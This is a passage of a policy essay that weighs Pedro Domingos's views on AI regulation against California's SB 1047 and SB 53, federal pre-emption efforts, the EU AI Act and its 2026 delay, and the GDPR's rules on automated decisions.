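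The vagueness of "reasonable care" had a drawback, however. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a message attached to the *Open Letter* that developers would have to guess what courts would later find reasonable, and that the safest course would be to copy everyone else. The bill's text partly supports him. In judging a developer's care, a court would consider whether the developer's safety plan was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models. A company could earn credit for a superior plan, but a judge would find it hard to rank a new method against established ones, so company lawyers would have reason to prefer the established ones.

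If Domingos is right that the risks are imaginary, a developer would have found nothing in its tests and could have released its model. It would still have had to pay for the tests, audits and lawyers. How serious a burden this would have been depends on the size of the company.

### Which companies it would have reached

SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as Biden's order. At $2 a chip-hour, a training run at that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so it would also have exceeded the bill's $100 million cost threshold. A start-up that had raised $30 million and spent all of it on training could have bought 15 million chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a fifth of the compute threshold.

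To reach the limit for fine-tuning, a developer had to spend $10 million and use 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That many operations cost about $42 million at the same prices, so the effective limit was higher than the $10 million given in Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* and most short accounts. The $10 million figure would have become the effective limit only if the price of a chip-hour fell below 48 cents.

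Having two conditions also dealt with Ng's worry that cheaper computing would subject small companies to a fixed compute threshold. If the price of a chip-hour fell to $1, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost $69 million and the bill would not cover it. A developer would need to use about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to be covered. But a model that became cheap enough to be exempt could still be dangerous, and the state agency could not have closed that gap because it could change only the compute figures.

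The only start-ups SB 1047 would have covered were therefore those that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to compete at the frontier, and a company that can spend $139 million on one training run can afford an auditor. The bill's supporters were right, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the vast majority of start-ups would have had few or no new duties.

SB 1047 is a poor example of a law that protects large companies. Several signatories of the *Open Letter* called it regulatory capture, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the August changes, said only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. If the bill had helped large companies at the expense of small ones, it would have done so indirectly, through its effect on the supply of open-weight models.

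### Open-weight models and the shutdown duty

Many start-ups build their products on models that larger companies have trained and published. Cole Roberts, whose company Tulip Trials works in health care, told Newsom that the company could not do its work without open-source AI. If SB 1047 had led Meta to stop publishing its best models, such companies would have had to buy access from OpenAI or Google.

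Meta's Llama 3.1, the most powerful open-weight model of that summer, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. A successor three times as large would have crossed the bill's computing threshold.

The shutdown duty would not have stopped Meta from publishing such a successor. The final text defined a full shutdown as halting the training of a covered model and any copies "controlled by" the developer. A developer doesn't control a copy that a stranger has downloaded and runs on their own machines, so it would not have had to be able to shut that copy down. Separately, operators of very large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down what a customer was running on them if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model.

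The restriction on release would have been a greater obstacle. Developers would have had to consider what a model might do after other people modified it. As with licensing, this would have been hardest on open-weight developers, who would have had to show that the model posed no unreasonable risk even with its safeguards removed. Anyone else who spent enough on fine-tuning to create a new covered model would have taken on the duties for that model, but almost all fine-tuning costs far less.

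The bill would have restricted open-weight models only if they were strong enough to help with a critical harm. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, warned Newsom that it would make publishing weights "far too risky" for large organisations. If company lawyers were nervous, that could have been true even of harmless models. Domingos wants everybody to have AI so that everybody can find the bugs, which is a good reason to resist such caution for most models. It is a bad reason to resist it for a model that can help make a biological weapon, because nobody can recall the model once a user has discovered that ability.

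Domingos should find SB 1047's shutdown requirement easy to accept, given his own view of AI. He has compared AI to a car whose driver needs only the steering wheel and the pedals, and one of those pedals is the brake. The bill required developers to build in a way to shut their models down and to state in writing when they would use it. It left that decision to them, but required them to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Domingos may have explained his view of kill switches in his interview with Eye on A.I., but the notes don't make clear which side he took.

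### The supporters' case

Hinton wrote to California's leaders on 7 August with two other AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it had no licensing regime and did not make companies ask a government agency for permission to train a model (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*).

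The bill's supporters were right that it did not require licensing, so a start-up would not have needed official approval to release its first product. Their description of the bill as the "bare minimum" is harder to defend, because it included compulsory audits, punitive damages and a ban on some releases.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had recently worked at OpenAI, supported the bill, although OpenAI opposed it. His *In Support of SB 1047* pointed out that Wiener had revised the bill after consulting nearly every faction in AI. Wiener denied that there was a trade-off between innovation and safety. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

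Supporters also argued that leading developers were already testing their models and publishing safety plans voluntarily. A law was still needed because voluntary promises are least reliable when keeping them means losing a race to a rival. If a company's tests reveal something alarming a week before a competitor's launch, a legal duty gives it a reason to wait that its shareholders will understand. Domingos accepts this reasoning for cars and planes but rejects it for AI models, because he doubts that the tests would ever find anything alarming enough to matter.

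### Newsom's veto

Newsom gave two main reasons in his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

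The second reason is close to Domingos's preference for rules on applications. The first is almost the reverse of his view, since if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy is to cover more models. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". *AI bill vetoed, what's next*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, sensibly concludes that the governor was worried about regulating general capabilities instead of uses, not about regulating too early. Domingos shares Newsom's worry but also worries about regulating too early.

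Newsom's reasons also support a second bill better than they support a veto. The possible danger of small models does not make it safe to leave large ones unregulated. And regulators would not classify a bedroom as a high-risk setting, even though someone could plan an attack from one.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations". Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend safeguards, and Wiener later used their recommendations to write a new bill.

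### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. It still regulates at the model level, but it mostly requires developers to publish what they are doing about catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

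| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Must be public, but the developer sets the standards |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
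| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days in most cases |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and keeps the plan for a public computing cluster. Mowshowitz had described most of SB 1047 as a duty to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it, which was generous to SB 1047 but describes SB 53 well.

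The revenue threshold makes it even harder to argue that the bill protects large companies. A start-up that spends $139 million on a training run but has little revenue has to publish only a basic report on its model. A company at the $500 million threshold that spends $5 million a year on compliance loses 1% of its revenue, while its smaller rivals avoid most of the cost. The bill's weakness is that it is too lenient on large companies. As the California State Assembly's analysis noted, it prescribed no particular standards, so a company can comply by publishing a poor plan and following it.

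Domingos's complaints about slow approval don't apply to SB 53, because the law doesn't require approval. Publishing safety plans even partly fits his wish to expose AI to public scrutiny. His objection to regulating models themselves still applies, but it is hard to name useful work that this law prevents.

There is little evidence yet on how SB 53 has affected California's AI companies. It has not visibly stopped them, since 2026 brought the leaps in autonomy and cyber capability that Axios described. They might still have moved faster without the law, because legal review can slow a company without outsiders noticing. The effect on safety is just as uncertain. Amodei complained in June that transparency laws "are not enough", which would be an unexpected complaint if SB 53 were crippling the industry.

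### Federal attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state AI regulation have also tried to block it at the federal level. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. In February 2026 Wiener proposed SB 53 as a model for a national law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

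The House's ban would have gone further than the position Domingos took in 2023, which accepted rules on applications of AI. The ban covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, so it would have blocked many state rules on the use of AI in hiring and lending, along with rules on frontier models.

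## The EU AI Act

Domingos has criticised the European Union's AI Act. Most of the Act governs how AI is used, which he said in 2023 should be regulated, but one chapter governs general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the company is based.

### What the Act requires

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, untargeted internet scraping to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, are allowed under conditions. The provider (the company that develops and sells the system) must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the system so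 that a person can oversee it. Lighter transparency rules require that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot and that the output of image generators be marked as artificial. The Act adds no new duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

Under the chapter on general-purpose models, developers must document each model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. Unless the developer successfully contests the presumption, it must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Llama 3.1, which SB 1047 would not have covered, took almost four times as many operations to train as the European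 threshold.

Different parts of the EU AI Act apply from different dates. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
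| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

### The delay of 2026

The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did so in July 2026. Companies had expected to comply by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The Omnibus concedes that the delays made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". It also simplified quality management for small and medium-sized companies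 and added the ninth ban.

The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that commentators saw American pressure behind the revision, and that groups such as Access Now feared losing protections they had lobbied for. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the EU gained time without fixing its excessive demands on high-risk systems.

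The Act's history partly supports Domingos's 2023 prediction that rules written in advance would almost certainly be wrong. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators had to add one as the technology changed. They then set deadlines for high-risk systems before anyone had written the standards. But the Omnibus mostly changed the timetable, and CV sorting and credit scoring are still on the list of high-risk uses.

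The delay also means that the chapter on models already applies, with fines, while the largest set of rules on applications will not begin for another year. Domingos is unlikely to welcome this result.

### Data under the mattress

In a 2024 interview with the Portuguese news agency Lusa, Domingos called the way AI is being regulated "completely wrong, particularly in Europe", which he said had "a certain tradition of absurd regulations". Notícias ao Minuto's *Pedro Domingos* gives his words in English. He said one of the mistakes was privacy. He thinks people should ask how to use their data for their own benefit and for causes they believe in, rather than how to keep it from companies. He said the effect of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, was "like putting money under the mattress".

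Money under a mattress is safe but earns nothing. Keeping data separate loses even more, because much of its value comes from combining it. If a drug has a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, a hospital with records of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of never seeing a case, while a pool of a million records would contain about 100. Unlike money, data can also be lent to many borrowers at once. But a leaked medical history can't be taken back the way savings can be withdrawn from a bank.

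The mattress image suits the GDPR better than the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a company that collects personal data for one purpose cannot freely reuse it for another, but the best uses of data in machine learning often emerge after collection. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR to Remain Competitive* (2019) made a narrower complaint, asking the EU to allow reuse that poses only minimal risk. However, the GDPR also lets people consent to sharing their data and gives them a right to move it from one company to another, which is close to what Domingos wants.

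Domingos is right that the GDPR's privacy protections have a cost, and there is good evidence for it. The economist Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. They estimated that the law led European firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less processing, as if data had become 20% more expensive, with higher costs for smaller firms. The study didn't measure how much privacy people gained, so it can't show whether the law was worthwhile.

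The AI Act, by contrast, mostly leaves data protection law unchanged. Its changes partly loosen that law by letting providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to other AI providers and to organisations that use AI.

Domingos also told Lusa that digital literacy was "the essential point of all this". The Act originally required companies to ensure that staff working with AI understood it. The Omnibus reduced this to a duty to support staff in learning about AI, partly because the stricter version burdened small companies. The original duty was one part of the Act that served Domingos's aim, though he may not regret the change, since he wanted training in schools and throughout working life.

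### The 2018 post on deep learning

Domingos criticized European technology law before the AI Act. In January 2018, four months before the GDPR took effect, he warned on Twitter that it was "making deep learning illegal". He reasoned that the law would require algorithms to explain their output, which deep neural networks could not do. Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018) describes the heated argument that followed. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that this would make human intelligence illegal too, since it is equally unexplainable.

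The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. It allows them in some cases, for instance with explicit consent, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the result. Companies must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The relevant articles do not contain the phrase "right to explanation", and the law mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding by itself.

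Lawyers disagreed about how much explanation the GDPR required. KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018) reports the view of Sandra Wachter of Oxford that companies had to explain how a system works in general, but not why it reached a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that a right to "meaningful information" about the logic is in effect a right to explanation.

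Domingos's conclusion doesn't follow even if Selbst and Powles are right, because a company can explain a decision without explaining every weight in a network. Wachter and two colleagues proposed telling people what would have changed the result. A bank could tell an applicant that it refused a loan because they earned £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. The bank only has to rerun the model with different incomes to find this out. Also, many uses of deep learning, such as translation, don't involve decisions about people.

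The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in February 2025, in a case where a phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to know how the system had used her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The ruling supports Domingos's belief that Europe would demand explanations, but contradicts his belief that this would end deep learning.

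Deep learning went on to spread through European business. Mistral, a French developer of large language models, was founded five years after the GDPR took effect. The nearest thing to a ban came in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT taken offline there for about a month. Its objections included the use of personal data in training and the lack of age checks, so the law did obstruct a deep-learning product, though not for the reason Domingos gave. The Omnibus lists categories of machine-learning systems, including generative AI, that certification bodies can apply to assess.

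### A hiring system under the Act

Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that sells software for reading CVs and ranking applicants will have to test the software's accuracy, examine the training data for bias, keep records and tell employers how to supervise the rankings. It will assess its own compliance and enter the product in an EU database, but it will not need an official's approval first. An employer that uses the software will have to put a competent person in charge of it and inform the applicants. A rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the software played.

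By his own principle, Domingos should accept that the law can regulate this product, since hiring is a specific application. He should also welcome the accuracy test, because software that rejects good applicants is the kind of incompetent AI he considers today's biggest problem. He would probably object to much of the paperwork, judging by his complaints about drug approval.

Domingos would object more strongly to some ways of correcting bias. In a September 2023 episode of the Portuguese podcast 45 Graus, *#149 Pedro Domingos*, he said a bank should predict whether a loan applicant will repay using every relevant variable, including postcode and income, even if these are correlated with race. In his view, unequal results for different races do not prove discrimination, and altering a model to remove them only makes it racist in another direction. He agreed that a system trained on human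 decisions copies human prejudice, and proposed training it on what borrowers actually did instead.

For hiring, this would mean training the software on how well employees performed instead of on whom managers chose. The Act's bias check points the same way, but the remedy is harder to apply than in lending. Repayment is a fact in the bank's records, while job performance usually means a manager's rating, which can contain the same prejudice. If 1,000 people apply and the employer hires 50, there is also no record of how the other 950 would have done. (Banks have this second problem too, since they never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid.)

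Suppose the software finds that career breaks slightly predict poorer performance, and women have more of them. Under Domingos's rule, the software would keep the variable because it is relevant. The Act requires providers to guard against discrimination that EU law already prohibits, though it does not require equal hiring rates. Under existing EU law, an employer who uses a criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage must show that it is a necessary and appropriate means to a legitimate aim. A slight gain in accuracy might not be enough. If career breaks predicted nothing, both Domingos's rule and the Act would favor dropping them.

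### The chapter on models

Domingos's principle rules out the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. He also thinks the danger behind the systemic-risk rules is tiny. On the podcast 45 Graus, he put the probability of machines turning against people at 0.001%.

That is a small number, but if the outcome were human extinction, the expected loss would still be about 80,000 lives in a population of eight billion. A rule that removed a tenth of the risk would save 8,000 lives on average, which could justify a fair amount of testing. Domingos answered on the podcast that AI is much more likely to save humanity from extinction than to cause it. That would be a strong argument against a long pause, but it is weaker against the EU's duties to test and report, which need not delay a model much.

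The new ban on generating intimate images shows how hard it is to regulate uses separately from models. Domingos should have no objection to it in principle, because it targets a specific abuse. But it also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, so a company that never intended this use has to build safeguards into a general product. A duty on users alone would achieve little, as with the weapons and cyberattacks covered by SB 1047.

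### Whether the Act holds Europe back

In February 2024, Domingos discussed the AI Act on *Why Europe is losing the AI Battle*, an episode of the Fidias EU Parliament podcast. The Act did not enter into force until that August, so it cannot have caused Europe's lag up to then, except perhaps by discouraging investors in advance. Its requirements may slow European companies in future, but the gap with America was already wide.

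The best-known product delays also had legal causes other than the AI Act. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't release it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Meta held back its AI assistant until March 2025 amid a dispute over data protection. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones until April 2025, citing the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These delays support Domingos's general complaint about European regulation better than his complaint about the AI Act.

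The Act's estimated costs are modest for large companies. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. At the upper end, a start-up with one hiring product and €500,000 in annual revenue would spend 8% of that revenue, while a rival with €50 million would spend less than 0.1%. Domingos's charge that regulation protects large companies therefore applies to the kind of rule he accepts. It may apply more strongly there, because a compute threshold exempts small model developers, while a small company selling CV-sorting software has most of the same duties as a large one.

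Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of EU digital rules in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, including overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act, but he also blamed scarce capital, expensive energy and a fragmented market. European companies were paying two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, a major concern for data centre operators. Fragmentos do Caos (2026), a Portuguese blog, cites a European Investment Bank estimate that European funds raise 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States. For a start-up that cannot raise $100 million for a training run, the lack of capital is a bigger problem than a €40,400 compliance bill.

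The Act's defenders argue that it reduces fragmentation, because companies can follow one set of rules instead of 27 national ones. American companies selling in Europe also have to obey the Act, so it gives them no direct advantage there, although European start-ups depend more on their home market. The Commission's main argument is that the Act will increase trust in AI. It points out that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard for them to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated them unfairly. If the Act makes buyers more willing to use AI in such cases, it could increase demand for AI. That is plausible, but there will be no direct evidence for it, or for the claim that the high-risk rules stifle innovation, until those rules apply.
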